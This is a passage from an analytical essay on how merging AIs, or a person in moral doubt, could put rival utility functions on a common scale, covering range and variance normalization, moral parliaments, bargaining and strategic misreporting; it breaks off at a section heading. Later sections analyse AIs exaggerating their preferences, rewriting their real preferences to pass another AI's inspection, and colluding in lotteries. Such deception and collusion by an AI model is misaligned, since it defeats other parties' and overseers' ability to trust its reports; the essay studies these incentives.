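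Settling such disputes reintroduces an exchange rate, because any settlement implies how much of one side's utility the parliament gives up for a gain to the other. But this rate is like a market price, which does not measure one side's satisfaction against the other's. Robbins made this point about buying bread. A customer compares a sixpenny loaf with other uses of sixpence, and the baker makes a similar comparison, but neither has to compare the customer's satisfaction with the baker's. A sceptic can therefore accept the parliament, as long as nobody takes the terms of a deal as evidence of which theory had more at stake. The delegates use all the information about strength of preference within each theory, and the parliament discards only the overall size of a theory's values. Multiplying them all by 1,000 would not earn the theory any extra delegates, so it cannot dominate just by treating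 everything as enormously important.

Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can choose compromises that no weighted sum would select, such as an option below the straight line between the options that two theories rank highest. Their voting rule would not produce that result with two theories, at least if the delegates care about expected value. The lottery the delegates face without a deal lies on the line, so any option both sides prefer to it must lie above the line.

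Parliaments can also run into a paradox that Arrow illustrated with three voters choosing between disarmament, cold war and hot war. Suppose one voter ranks them in that order, another ranks cold war first, then hot war, then disarmament, and the third ranks hot war first, then disarmament, then cold war. Two of the three prefer disarmament to cold war, two prefer cold war to hot war, and two prefer hot war to disarmament. Three equally credible theories could produce the same cycle if the parliament considered the options two at a time.

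### Adopting a scale as a convention

If the sceptics are right, two merging AIs have no common scale to discover, and neither can accuse the other of getting it wrong. Several of the methods that sceptics use for moral uncertainty would not suit them. Following the favourite theory would mean doing whatever the stronger AI wanted, so the weaker one would refuse to merge. A parliament is more promising, but it relies on delegates believing that a lottery will decide the outcome, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. AIs that inspect the procedure before agreeing to it would discover this. The lottery would then have to be real, because otherwise an AI with most of the delegates would have no reason to compromise.

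Rival agents could still adopt a common scale by convention. List notes that evidence alone does not settle what a foreign word means, but long-standing conventions settle it well enough for people to translate. List describes two possible conventions for utility. We can give certain situations the same significance for everyone, or assume a fixed link between utility and something observable. For example, two AIs could stipulate that controlling everything is worth 1 to each and controlling nothing is worth 0, or that a given amount of computing power is worth the same to both.

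Robbins had no objection to conventions of this kind, as long as nobody presented them as science. In his 1938 comment *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender". Someone who adopts a normalization on these terms claims only that it is a workable basis for agreement.

Agreeing on a scale is harder than agreeing on the meaning of a word, though. Speakers mostly want to use the same word and care little which one it is, but every choice of scale favours somebody. In the six-outcome example, A does better if they equalise ranges and B does better if they equalise variances. If there is no true scale, neither can offer evidence that its proposal is correct.

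## Which options and whose probabilities set the scale

To set a common scale, two agents who agree to equalise the ranges or variances of their utilities must also agree on the list of options used to calculate them. The same rule can favour A on one list and B on another, so agents who agree on the rule could still quarrel over the list.

### Outcomes that nobody would choose

If we add a seventh outcome to the example, worth −1 to A and 0.3 to B, no sensible compromise would select it, because both agents prefer outcome 4. But A's utilities now run from −1 to 1, while B's range is still 1. Rescaling A's utilities to run from 0 to 1 puts outcome 4 at 0.5 for A instead of 0. Outcome 4 then scores 1.5 in total against 1.3 for outcome 1, so range normalization switches from A's favourite to B's. Variance normalization moves in the same direction, since *k* rises from about 1.65 to 2.48.

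A's preferences among the original six outcomes haven't changed, and it loses only because the list now includes something it would hate. In a merger, B would have a motive to list every disaster that could happen to A, and A could do the same to B. For example, adding an eighth outcome worth 0 to A and −1 to B doubles B's range too, and outcome 1 wins again by 1.65 to 1.5.

Dropping every outcome that all the agents would reject in favour of another, as *Quantifying Inefficiency* does, removes the incentive to list disasters. In the example, this leaves outcome 4 and the three equivalent outcomes 1, 2 and 3. A's range is then 1 and B's is 0.7, so outcomes 1 and 4 tie and the agents still need some other way to choose between them.

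### Counting the same outcome more than once

If the merged agent could bring about outcome 4 by pressing any of three buttons, we might list that outcome three times, giving eight entries instead of six. Armstrong's comparison of the rules showed that such copies don't affect range normalization, but they do affect variance normalization. Over the eight entries, A's standard deviation is about 0.484 and B's is about 0.380. Outcome 1 now scores 2.86 and outcome 4 scores 2.63, so the variance rule's choice switches from B's favourite back to A's. One extra copy is enough to cause the switch, with scores of 2.86 and 2.79.

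Listing B's favourite option more than once hurts B, because the copies increase the spread of B's utilities and the rule then shrinks B's unit. B would therefore prefer a list that includes its favourite only once, but no fact about the world determines how many times it should appear. Building a factory could count as one option, or as one option for each possible site.

Weighting the options helps with part of this. If outcome 4 has a weight of one sixth, giving each of its three versions one eighteenth keeps the variance the same. Gustafsson accepts that this works when someone merely describes an option in more detail. But when a new duplicate becomes available, such as an equally good second route to the same result, the scale can still change, because the original and the duplicate together have a higher prior probability than the original alone.

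Nash's bargain avoids both problems in this example. If the agents still get 0 when talks fail, adding the disaster or the copies doesn't change the 71% chance of outcome 1, unless B can threaten A with the disaster.

### A cycle from rescaling at every decision

Narrow normalization sets the scale using only the options actually on offer. This seems to avoid arguments about imaginary options, but *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves, using three theories and three options, that it can lead to cyclical choices.

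| Theory | Credence | Option X | Option Y | Option Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 40% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 30% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 30% | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With only two options on offer, every narrow statistical rule treats the gap between them as the same size under every theory, so the option with more credence behind it wins. Theories R and T rank Y above X, so the person chooses Y by 70% to 30%. Theories R and S rank Z above Y, so the person chooses Z, also by 70% to 30%. But only R ranks Z above X, so the person chooses X by 60% to 40%, which completes a cycle.

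The last choice goes wrong because it ignores the sizes of the gaps in the original numbers. R puts a gap of 2 between Z and X, while S and T each put a gap of 1 between them. All three theories assign the same three values in different orders, so the numbers are already comparable whether we equalize ranges or variances. Weighting them by credence and adding them up gives X 0.9, Y 1.0 and Z 1.1. Z beats X on this fixed scale because R's larger gap outweighs the higher combined credence of S and T. Narrow normalization discards the difference in gap size whenever the menu shrinks to two options.

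An agent with such a cycle might pay a small fee to swap X for Y, another to swap Y for Z and a third to get X back. In their book, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord doubt that such cases matter much, citing the philosopher Arif Ahmed's suggestion that an agent can regulate its choices to avoid the loss. Gustafsson replies that even very simple reasoning backwards from the last trade defeats this defence. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord treat the cycle as a reason to reject narrow normalization, though not necessarily a decisive one.

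### A prior over every possible decision

Broad normalization sets each theory's scale once, for every decision the agent might face. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord average a theory's range or variance over the possible sets of options, weighting each set by the probability of facing it. They think an even more important reason for doing this than the cycle is that a decision about whether to lie can then have high stakes for Kantianism and low stakes for utilitarianism, whereas a narrow rule gives both the same stakes every time.

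Sepielli had suggested a simpler version that uses all conceivable options at once. One difficulty is that on many moral views an option has no single value, because its value depends on what else the person could do. Rescuing one of two drowning children may be admirable if the other is out of reach, but wrong if saving both would have been just as easy.

Broad normalization still gives theories equal influence overall, which seems wrong if one of them demands little. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion of taking it easy. This person should surely put more effort into helping strangers than into bowling, but normalization gives the two views equal influence. Baker concludes that normalization is "entirely insensitive" to intuitive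 differences in stakes. That is too strong for the broad version, which lets stakes differ between decisions, but the objection to equal stakes overall remains. Baker also notes that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively defended the narrow version in their 2020 book, although two of them argued for the broad one in an article the same year.

The broad version needs probabilities for all the decisions an agent might face. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord use the agent's fundamental prior, the credences it has before taking any evidence into account, because these never change. If the scale used the agent's current beliefs, which seem the natural source, it would change as the agent learned. The agent might then choose one option while knowing that it would soon wish it had chosen another. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a person should do now depends on the priors they once had.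 The economist Marcus Pivato objects, and Gustafsson agrees, that the only justification anyone has given for this choice of probabilities is that the theory needs it to work.

Two rivals can also fight over the prior. In the six-outcome example, suppose outcome 4 has some prior weight and the other five outcomes share the rest equally. Variance normalization picks outcome 4 if its weight is below about 26% and outcome 1 if its weight is higher. So B would argue for a low weight on outcome 4, its own favourite, and A would argue for a high one.

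Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider a similar worry about people whose priors differ. They reply that disagreement about probabilities is already a problem for any method of combining people's preferences, so all such methods have to assume a single set of credences, and variance normalization adds no new problem. I doubt this holds for merging AIs. Two AIs that started from different priors might pool all their evidence and come to agree about everything they expect to happen. Those shared beliefs would be enough to evaluate a weighted sum of their utilities, but the broad scale would still require them to agree on a prior.

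A broad scale is also hard to use, because a person has to know roughly where an option falls among all possible options, and often they will have little idea. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept this because they want to say what makes a choice correct, not to offer a procedure for making it. Engineers building a merged agent need an actual number for each scale, so they can't ignore the problem as easily. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested that variance might be the easiest property to estimate, because a random sample of options is enough. Finding the best and worst options by listing them all is often infeasible, and an adversary could exploit the list. But a sample has to come from some distribution, so the agents must settle the prior first.

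### Utilities with no upper or lower limit

Unlike range normalization, variance normalization can handle some theories without a best or worst outcome, such as total utilitarianism. But the scale it gives them depends heavily on how quickly the prior probability falls as options become more extreme.

Suppose a theory values the first option on an endless list at 1, the second at 2 and so on. If the prior gives these options probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and so on, halving each time, the standard deviation of the theory's utilities is about 1.41. If the probabilities are 2/3, 2/9 and so on, each a third of the last, it is about 0.87. The theory's normalized utilities are therefore 63% larger under the second prior. Few people could say which of these priors they had, and two AIs with a stake in the answer would have no reason to agree on one.

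The rule fails if value grows faster. With the first prior and an *n*th option worth 1.5ⁿ, the mean is the sum of 0.75ⁿ, which is 3. The average squared value is the sum of 1.125ⁿ, which diverges, so the variance is infinite. Dividing by it would reduce the theory's utilities to zero and leave the theory with no influence, simply because it assigns such high stakes to rare cases. The mean absolute difference is still finite here, but it too would fail if the values doubled at each step.

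Some decision theorists hold that a rational agent's utilities must have limits. Baker argues that a person with real moral doubts can't rule out unlimited moral theories by extending this requirement to them. One can coherently hold, as Baker does, that one more orphan's well-being matters just as much however many orphans there already are. It also seems rational to value each extra happy day as much as the one before. If so, rationality does not require utilities to have limits.

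Two AIs with unbounded utilities may still get finite ranges by normalizing over the policies they could carry out, as Armstrong does. An AI that values every extra paperclip equally can turn only a limited amount of matter into paperclips, so its utility has a finite range over those policies. But it may not know how much matter it can reach, in which case the scale depends on its guess.

### Learning the size of the universe

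Dai (2014), in *Is the Potential Astronomical Waste in Our Universe Too Small to Care About?*, describes what can follow from such a guess. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the far future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. Both think it equally likely that the universe can support about 10¹²⁰ computing operations or a vastly larger number. They can both gain from a bet in which Tom gives Eve his $1 million if the universe turns out to be small, and Eve gives Tom $100,000 if it turns out to be large. Tom accepts these unequal terms because he has so much more to gain in a large universe.

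If one person is torn between the two views, and each view has delegates in a moral parliament, the delegates would make the same trade with their votes. Cosmologists now think the universe is the small kind, so the delegates who care about the far future would have lost almost all their influence by betting on a large one. Dai took this as a reason to doubt the parliament, but saw that forbidding such trades could lead the person to choose an option that no theory prefers and some consider worse.

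Normalization produces the same result without any delegates. Suppose control of all the resources is worth 1 to Eve in either universe, while to Tom it is worth 1 in the small universe and 1 million in the large one. Before anyone knows the size, Eve's range is 1 and Tom's is about 500,000. Dividing each agent's utilities by their range leaves control worth 1 to Eve in either universe, but makes it worth about 2 to Tom in the large universe and 0.000002 in the small one. A merged agent that weights them equally will therefore do whatever Tom wants if the universe is large and whatever Eve wants if it is small.

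Eve and Tom could recalculate the scale after learning the universe's size. Their ranges would then be equal in both universes, and they might split the resources evenly, which looks fairer after the fact. But both would have expected to do better under a plan made in advance that gave Eve everything in the small universe and Tom 90% in the large one. Eve's expected utility would rise from 0.5 to 0.55, and Tom's from about 250,000 to 450,000.

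I think this makes the fixed scale easier to defend for merging AIs than for a person in moral doubt. Two AIs that merged before learning the size would have made a real bet, and the loser would have accepted the risk. A person who never made such a bet can reasonably ask why their former ignorance of cosmology should determine what they do now. AIs that merge after learning the size can raise the same objection, so the scale can depend on when AIs merge.

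### When the parties' beliefs differ

Tom and Eve agree about the probabilities. If they did not, a merged agent with fixed weights could choose badly even on a scale they both accepted. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* shows why with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The robot's camera will show the cake with either a red or a green tint. Alice is 90% sure the tint will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

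Both would like the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, from this plan and only 20 from an even split. But suppose the robot looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. If Alice's weight is below one third, the robot gives Bob everything. If her weight is between one third and two thirds, it divides the cake evenly, and if her weight is above two thirds, it gives her everything. The cake's colour can affect the robot's choice only by breaking a tie when her weight is exactly one third or two thirds. Critch proves that even then, at least one of them expects less than 27.

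The robot can carry out the better plan by multiplying each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the camera shows. If the weights start equal and the tint is red, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1, a ratio of nine to one, so Alice gets the cake. Any starting weight for Alice between about 18% and 82% gives the same plan. By Critch's theorem, which covers any number of steps, a policy is Pareto-efficient exactly when it follows this rule from some pair of starting weights and uses each party's own beliefs to estimate what that party would gain.

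Fixed weights therefore still work for choosing a complete plan at the outset, but they fail when the agent reapplies them after each observation. On this account, the scale sets only the starting value of *k*, which then changes with the parties' predictions. For example, if Alice gives a probability of 60% to each of the next 50 observations and Bob gives 50%, her weight relative to his grows by a factor of about 9,000.

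Bob agrees to this only because he expects his own predictions to do better. Critch assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still sees no reason to change its mind. Without that assumption, Bob might treat Alice's confidence as evidence and revise his beliefs before betting against her. The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. The parties may also gain by misreporting their beliefs as well as their utilities.

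### Choices that every theory regrets

A person's credence in a moral theory can also change, and Gustafsson uses this to argue against methods that avoid comparing theories. Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories and is about to read a new argument that will raise their credence in one of them to 60%, but they don't know which. The argument also determines which choice they will face.

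| The argument favours | Option | Value on Theory 1 | Value on Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| Theory 1 | Down | 4 | 4 |
| Theory 2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| Theory 2 | Down | 4 | 4 |

There are only two options each time, so narrow normalization follows the more credible theory and goes up in both cases. If Theory 1 is true, the argument has a 60% chance of favouring it, so the plan's expected value beforehand is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4. Going down in both cases would be worth 4. The same calculation applies if Theory 2 is true. So whichever theory is right, the person follows a worse plan than one they could have chosen. Following the favourite theory, choosing the option most likely to be right, or using the Borda rule leads to the same mistake.

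The recommended plan still loses, by 5.3 to 6 on both theories, in a longer case from Gustafsson where chance sets the stakes independently of the news. The result therefore doesn't depend on the link between the news and the stakes, which may look contrived. A person could avoid the mistake by choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that they would then be ignoring the new argument and letting options that are no longer available influence their choice.

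The argument doesn't apply to broad normalization if its scale stays fixed. Let one unit on Theory 2 be worth *k* units on Theory 1. After news that favours Theory 1, going up scores 3 + 0.4*k* and going down scores 2.4 + 1.6*k*, so going up scores higher only if *k* is below 0.5. After news that favours Theory 2, going up scores higher only if *k* is above 2. No value of *k* makes going up the better choice both times. Gustafsson concedes that maximizing expected value never falls into this trap as long as the exchange rate between theories stays the same, even if the rate is arbitrary.

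The reason is the same one behind Critch's result. The person's credence in Theory 1 rises from 50% to 60% because the favourable argument was more likely if Theory 1 is true, so the weights shift just as an efficient plan requires. But Gustafsson's argument is a problem for a broad scale that uses current beliefs about which options will arise, since each piece of news could then alter the exchange rate. His only objections to a scale based on a fixed prior are the separate ones that the prior is arbitrary and out of date. Two merging AIs could probably accept an arbitrary prior if both had agreed to it, and a merged agent that kept recalculating its scale would be a bigger risk to them.

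### Different weights for different options

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, let the weights vary in another way. They argue that a machine should trust a moral theory less where circumstances make its verdicts unreliable. A robot with little computing power, for example, should discount a theory that requires long calculations. They adjust the weights separately for each action, and prove that the result can violate unanimity, the condition that an option every theory prefers should win.

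In one example, a firefighting robot can save either a store of scarce insulin in the left room or a patient in the right room. It has 60% credence in act utilitarianism, which values going left at 1 and going right at 0, and 40% credence in a two-level utilitarianism, which values them at 4 and 3. The two-level theory judges going right by a simple rule about saving lives, so that verdict is reliable. The other three verdicts rest on calculations the robot does badly, so it multiplies the credence behind each of them by 0.1.

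For the left room, both credences shrink equally, so they are still 60% and 40% after rescaling, and going left scores 2.2. For the right room, they become about 13% and 87%, and going right scores 2.61. The robot goes right, although both theories prefer left.

Szabo and Modgil do not consider this a defect and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within separate groups can disappear or reverse in the combined data. In 1973, for example, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants, although women had the higher admission rate in four of the six largest departments. A larger share of the women than of the men had applied to departments that were hard to get into.

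The comparison seems doubtful to me, because an admission rate has a real zero and a utility does not. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's values leaves its preferences unchanged. Going left then scores 1 and going right scores 0, so the robot goes left. Constants drop out of a weighted sum only if every option gets the same weights. With a single set of weights, going left scores exactly 1 more than going right, whatever the credences are. If the weights differ between options, the agents have to agree on a zero point as well as a unit.

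Two AIs would have reason to object to a merged agent built this way, since it could overrule them on a point where they agreed. If some calculations are unreliable, the merged agent could treat that as uncertainty about what each action would achieve and keep the weights the same for every option.

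## Whether rivals of unequal strength would accept an equal scale

Two AIs might agree on a list of options and a prior, and still see no reason for the scale to treat them equally. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* applies its principle of equal say to theories that one person finds equally credible. Citizens can appeal to a similar principle if they already accept that each of them counts equally. But a paperclip AI has no credence in the value of thumbtacks, and it need not share a society with the thumbtack AI. If it is the stronger of the two, it will want more than an equal say. The usual proposal is to give it a larger weight, but how much it gains from that weight depends on the scale.

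### What a 45% share means

Suppose the weights *p* and *q* add up to 1, and write S and T for whatever the rule equalises, such as each agent's range or standard deviation. The merged agent then maximises

(*p*/S)·A(x) + (*q*/T)·B(x).

Its choices depend only on how *p*/S compares with *q*/T. In the six-outcome example, switching from outcome 4 to outcome 1 raises A's utility by 1 and lowers B's by 0.7, so outcome 1 ranks above outcome 4 when *p*/S is more than 0.7 times *q*/T. The table shows how large A's weight must be for this.

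| What the rule equalises | Outcome 1 wins if A's weight is above |
|---|---|
| Best minus average | 36% |
| Best minus worst (range) | 41% |
| Average minus worst | 49% |
| Range over efficient outcomes | 50% |
| Variance | 54% |
| Mean absolute difference | 56% |
| Mean absolute deviation | 68% |

If A and B agree to give A a 45% weight, the merged agent chooses A's favourite outcome under range normalization and B's favourite under variance normalization. A weight of 45% on the equal-range scale produces the same merged agent as 57% on the equal-variance scale. A contract that gives A a 45% weight therefore doesn't determine the outcome unless it also names the scale.

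An AI's share of the weight can also differ from its share of the resources. Suppose the paperclip and thumbtack AIs each have a utility equal to the square root of the fraction of the metal they get, so both utilities run from 0 to 1. With weights of 60 and 40, the merged objective gives them about 69% and 31% of the metal. A 60–40 split would require weights of about 55 and 45.

A share has a definite meaning if it is a probability. A 45% chance of outcome 1 and a 55% chance of outcome 4 is the same lottery however the utilities are scaled. Two AIs that want to merge "in proportion to their strength" may have something like this lottery in mind, since the chance of winning a war is also a probability, but maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities doesn't generally produce one.

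### Agreeing on the outcome before the weights

Rivals that know their options can bargain over the outcome instead of a common scale. Suppose a war between A and B has a 20% chance of ending in outcome 6, the worst for both. If it doesn't, A has a 45% chance of winning, and the winner imposes its favourite outcome. A then expects 0.36 from fighting and B expects about 0.55. If A's weight is 45%, B would reject the result of range normalization and A would reject the result of variance normalization. The same is true with equal weights and an even fight.

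Both would accept any lottery that gives outcome 1 a probability between 36% and about 65% and outcome 4 the rest, so they have to bargain over which one to use. They can then describe the result with weights that make the two outcomes tie, and break the tie with the agreed lottery. A's weight is 41% if they equalise ranges and 54% if they equalise variances, but both weights describe the same deal, so neither AI has any reason to care which scale the engineers use.

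*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* recommends working in this order, because a scale chosen beforehand can leave one party giving and getting nothing back. In its example, player 1 can raise player 2's utility by 3 at a loss of 1 to itself. Player 2 can do nothing for player 1, since its only alternative action would hurt them both. The two players' utilities have the same variance and the same range, so under either variance or range normalization, player 1 should help player 2. A government that cared equally about both players might well order this, but a rival in player 1's position would decline to join.

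Unequal strength still matters in bargaining. Under Nash's symmetry condition, who contributed what matters only through the disagreement point. A weighted version of his rule can favour the stronger party, but the parties must then agree on the weights. "Split the gains equally" is no clearer, because the parties need a common scale to tell whether their gains are equal.

With three or more rivals, an equal scale does not prevent some of them from merging without the rest. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* shows that Nash's rule can select a deal that a smaller group would do better to leave. If each party's actions make a separate, additive contribution to everyone's utility, there is always some deal that no group would gain by leaving, provided that any group considering it expects the outsiders to choose, from their efficient responses, the one that is worst for the group.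 If the group instead expects each outsider to pursue only its own goals, there may be no such deal, because cooperation between two parties can harm a third.

### Agreeing on the weights before the options

Sometimes the parties can't bargain over outcomes. They may not know what options the merged agent will have, or there may be too many options to negotiate each one. They then need a rule in advance, and the choice of scale determines who gets what.

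Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* considers an extreme case, in which the agents live in distant parts of a very large universe and can never communicate. If they reason alike, though, one agent's decision to help the others is evidence that the others will help too. Each agent therefore has to work out alone what compromise all of them would adopt.

Oesterheld argues that an agent should not favour its own values. Suppose two agents in matching situations can each take 10 units for themselves or give the other 11. If both weight their own utility at 60% and the other's at 40%, both take the 10, because they value taking at 6 and giving at 4.4. With equal weights, both give and end up with 11. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* proves more generally that if agents' separate contributions add up and each agent's own frontier is smooth,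 they reach an efficient outcome only by all maximising the same weighted sum.

Oesterheld points out that giving every agent equal weight only moves the problem of setting weights to the choice of scale. Oesterheld rejects range normalization, the obvious candidate, because some agents would do better with no compromise at all. For example, a millionaire would have to devote half her resources to a beggar's wishes and receive little in return.

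The millionaire seems to need a larger weight, but weights proportional to wealth can favor her too much. Suppose she brings 99 units, the beggar brings 1, and both value resources by their square root. Equal weights give each of them 50, so she refuses. Weights of 99 to 1 leave the beggar with about 0.01 units, so he refuses. Weights of about 10 to 1 give each of them back what they brought, so they benefit only if cooperating adds to the total.

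Oesterheld's other example has two equally powerful agents. The first cares mainly about a state of the world that it can rarely bring about. The second divides all states into good and bad, and most decisions affect its chance of getting a good one. We can illustrate this with 100 decisions in which the agents want opposite things. The first agent has 0.01 at stake in 99 of them and 1 in the last, while the second has 1 at stake every time. If each controls a random half of the decisions, the first expects a total of 0.995 and the second expects 50.

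If they merge with equal weights, on a scale that sets each agent's largest gap in any decision to 1, the merged agent sides with the second agent in 99 decisions and is indifferent in the last. The first agent, which has the rare goal, therefore expects only 0.5. Equalising variances instead multiplies the first agent's utilities by about ten. The merged agent then sides with it in the one decision it cares about, so the first agent gets 1 and the second gets 99. Both do better than they would alone, although the first agent does only slightly better.

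This helps explain why Oesterheld calls variance normalization a promising line of research. But the example counts against only one version of range normalization. If the range covers complete plans for all 100 decisions, as in Armstrong's version, the first agent's utilities go up by a factor of about 50, and it wins the last decision here too.

Oesterheld proposes choosing weights that give every agent the same expected gain from the compromise, rather than fixing the scale directly. An agent's gain is its expected utility with the compromise minus its expected utility without it. Equalizing gains still requires comparing utilities between agents, but a mistaken comparison does less harm because every agent gains whichever scale they use. In the war example, equal gains require a 48% chance of outcome 1 on the equal-range scale and a 51% chance on the equal-variance scale. A and B might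 argue over those three percentage points, but both would do better with either lottery than by fighting.

Oesterheld leaves several details open. If many agents share the same goal, one of them may gain nothing by joining, since the others are already promoting that goal. Perhaps, then, gains should be proportional to the resources each set of values brings to the compromise. It is also unclear whether "without the compromise" means nobody cooperates or only that the agent in question stays out.

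Sometimes no weights give everyone a gain. In another of Oesterheld's examples, three players own two strawberry cakes and four vanilla cakes, and each values cake in proportion to the amount. One likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, one likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and one likes both equally. Some ways of sharing the cakes would make all three better off. But with fixed weights, each flavor goes entirely to the player with the highest weighted value for it, so at least one player gets nothing unless there is an exact tie. To share the cakes, the players would have to agree on a division or a lottery, which may be hard for agents who cannot communicate.

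Advance agreement can also leave a party worse off once the facts are known, as with Tom and Eve's bet on the size of the universe. Suppose two agents each control a cake machine, which can send one cake to its controller or 1.2 cakes to the other agent. The first agent values strawberry at 2 and vanilla at 1, and the second has the opposite tastes. Both machines will make the same flavour, and each flavour is equally likely. If the agents agree beforehand to weight their utilities equally, all the cake goes to whoever likes that flavour more, so each expects a utility of 2.2, compared with 1.5 if each keeps its own cake. If the machines turn out to make vanilla, the first agent gets nothing and will want new weights.

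Doubling the first agent's weight at that point, as variance normalization would, leads each agent to send its cake to the other, and both then get 1.2 cakes instead of 1. But a policy of resetting the weights this way is worth only 1.8 to each agent in advance, so Oesterheld favours committing to the original weights.

### Exaggeration under equal ranges and equal variances

An agent with private preferences can try to get better terms by lying about them. The crudest lie, multiplying all its utilities by 1,000, fails because any rule that puts utilities on a common scale divides the 1,000 out again. Lies about how strongly the agent prefers some outcomes relative to others can still work.

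Suppose A and B have equal weights and their utilities are range-normalized. B honestly rates outcomes 1, 2 and 3 at 0.3, and outcome 1 beats outcome 4 by 1.3 to 1.0. If B rates those three outcomes at 0 instead, its range is still 1, so normalization leaves its ratings unchanged and outcomes 1 and 4 tie at 1.0. If A's weight were 45%, the same lie would make outcome 4 win by 0.55 to 0.45, whereas honest ratings would make outcome 1 win. A cannot exaggerate in the same way, because its honest ratings are already all 0 or 1.

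Variance normalization penalizes an agent for pushing its ratings towards the extremes, because this raises the variance and the rule then shrinks all the agent's utilities, but here the penalty is too small to offset the gain. B's lie raises its standard deviation by about 21% but widens the reported gap between outcomes 4 and 1 by 43%. B was already winning by about 0.31 standard deviations, and the lie increases its lead to 0.72. That doesn't change the choice when the weights are equal, but it raises the weight A needs to win from about 54% to 58%.

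The argument that variance normalization discourages lying assumes that B doesn't know which contests will be close. Under the assumptions of the voting-power proof, B's chance of deciding a contest is proportional to the gap it reports, and its benefit from deciding the contest is its true gap. B's expected gain is therefore proportional to the sum, over all pairs of outcomes, of the reported gap times the true gap. Variance normalization fixes the sum of the squares of the reported gaps, so B does best by telling the truth, with reported gaps proportional to the true ones. The lie about outcomes 1 to 3 would reduce its expected gain by about 8%.

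Range normalization lacks this property. Under the same ignorance, B does best by rating every outcome above its average at 1 and every other outcome at 0. B therefore rates outcome 4 at 1 and everything else at 0, which raises its expected gain by about 14%.

So under variance normalization, honest reporting benefits an agent only on average, when it doesn't know the other utilities. Suppose A knows that B is honest and that the contest is between outcomes 1 and 4. A can rate outcome 1 at 1, outcome 4 at 0 and everything else at 0.5. Hiding how much it likes outcomes 2 and 3 lowers the variance of A's ratings, so normalization widens the gap between outcomes 1 and 4 from 2 units to 3.46. Outcome 1 then wins easily. If B anticipated this and submitted the opposite ratings, the two reports would cancel out, leaving the merged agent indifferent between all six outcomes, including outcome 6,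 which both agents like least.

Jameson Quinn, a specialist in voting methods, has warned strongly against variance normalization. The argument for honesty requires voters to share the same beliefs about which outcomes are likely. Real voters don't, and Quinn considers the resulting strategic voting particularly bad. Quinn also objects that a voting method should ultimately be judged by how good the chosen outcomes are, not by how well it resists lying. The two opposite reports illustrate the first complaint, since they leave out the information that outcome 6 is bad for everybody.

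Lying does less harm under range normalization. When voters push their ratings to 0 or 1, the method becomes approval voting, a fairly good method in which each voter accepts or rejects each candidate. *Preference Intensity Representation* gives a general condition for such equivalences. It calls a ballot extremal if it doesn't amount to abstaining and isn't a mixture of other available ballots. Two methods that add up ballots are strategically equivalent in large elections if they have the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of scale. Range voting and approval voting meet this condition because any set of ratings between 0 and 1 is a mixture of sets of zeros and ones. The result doesn't carry over to small electorates, so two rivals can't rely on it.

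There is some experimental evidence that agents benefit from exaggerating their preferences. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that trains one language model for several groups. Each group submits a reward model, which scores possible responses. The company rescales each group's scores so that either the highest score or the total is 1, multiplies them by the size of the group, and trains the model to maximise the sum without straying too far from its starting point. If a group prefers some responses to others and gives even its least favourite a positive score, it can always gain by lying, for example by lowering that score. If its lowest score is already 0, honest reporting is still not its best strategy under a technical condition that Sun and colleagues consider very likely to hold.

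They tested this with Llama-2 7B, a fairly small language model, and two groups whose sizes were in the ratio 3:7, 5:5 or 7:3. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. To save computing, the company's rule chose among blends of two trained models. A group got a model it liked better either by overstating its size or by subtracting some of the other group's scores from its own. The second lie, the only one about preferences, worked even when the groups reported their sizes honestly.

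Sun and colleagues remove the incentive to lie by charging each group for the loss that its report causes the others. Honest reporting was then the best strategy in every case they tested. In the six-outcome example, suppose one unit on the equal-range scale is worth a dollar to both A and B. If B's lie produced a tie and the tie was broken in B's favor, B would gain 70 cents and owe a dollar. But this solution assumes that everyone values money at a constant rate, so money is already the common unit the rivals were looking for. Two merging AIs would also need someone else to keep the payments, since paying each other would change their incentives again.

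AIs that can inspect each other's programs may be able to detect lies without any payments. But an AI that expected an inspection could alter its real preferences beforehand. If B made itself truly rate outcomes 1 to 3 at 0, it would pass the inspection and gain the same advantage as it would by lying. Groups of AIs may also be able to collude. A comment on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* points out that if the baseline is a random dictator, two agents could coordinate the actions they submit to the lottery. Inspecting their preferences would not prevent this, because both could name a false favourite without changing their real preferences.

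## Experiments with learning agents that combine several objectives

Engineers already build AI systems that pursue several objectives at once, and they have to choose a scale for each objective before adding the objectives together. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman used moral theories as the objectives. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, to train agents that divided their credence between two theories.

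### Trolley problems on a grid

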